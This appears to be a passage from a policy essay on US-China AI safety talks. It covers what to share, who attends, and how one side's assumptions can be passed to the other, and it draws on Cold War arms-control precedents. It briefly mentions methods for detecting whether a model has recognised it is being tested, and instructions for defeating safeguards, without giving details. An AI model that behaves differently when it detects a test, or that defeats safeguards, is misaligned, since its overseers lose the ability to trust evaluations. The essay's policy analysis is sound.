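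Because the gap between the two countries' models is small, Chinese companies have less to gain from American explanations than they would if they were years behind, but a small gain matters more in a close race. Methods for reporting an incident, or for telling whether a model has recognised a test, are probably worth exchanging, but detailed instructions for defeating safeguards are not, at least until both sides have fixed the flaws. At Geneva, China wanted to go much further and do joint research, but American officials resisted because of possible military uses.

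A second difficulty is that the people who attend dialogues may lack important facts or influence. A university researcher in Shanghai may know no more about the Chinese army's AI than IMEMO's staff knew about Soviet missiles, and an American professor may know just as little about what OpenAI is testing this month. Governments could include company engineers in official delegations, but the engineers would then be advising on rules for their own products, much as the Soviet General Staff drafted limits on its own forces. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official talks matter because a signal from the top in Beijing lets people on the Chinese side engage. In the United States, access depends at least as much on the companies as on the government.

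One country's experts may pass on its assumptions along with its knowledge, and this is the hardest objection to answer. American company heads favour safety rules that involve extensive testing and verification, which a few rich firms can meet most easily. At the Security Council, Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when his company tried to defend itself against OpenAI's models, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Someone who had learned about AI safety only from the makers of closed models might not think of that case.

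The mirror-imaging that Van Cleave saw at SALT is a greater risk when nobody has a well-tested theory. Chinese experts who had simply absorbed an American view would also be of little use to their own leaders, who would suspect them of speaking for the other side. Exchanges are safer when both sides can object, as Soviet scientists did when they insisted on discussing offensive weapons along with missile defence.

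Some American officials are concerned instead about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This concern is about what negotiators should agree to, and a government that shares it has even more need of people who can tell what a technical proposal would lead to.

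To address the distrust, Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would exchange limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. This would reveal few secrets, but it would also teach the experts little beyond what was already public. At first, its main value would be in helping them learn whom to call.
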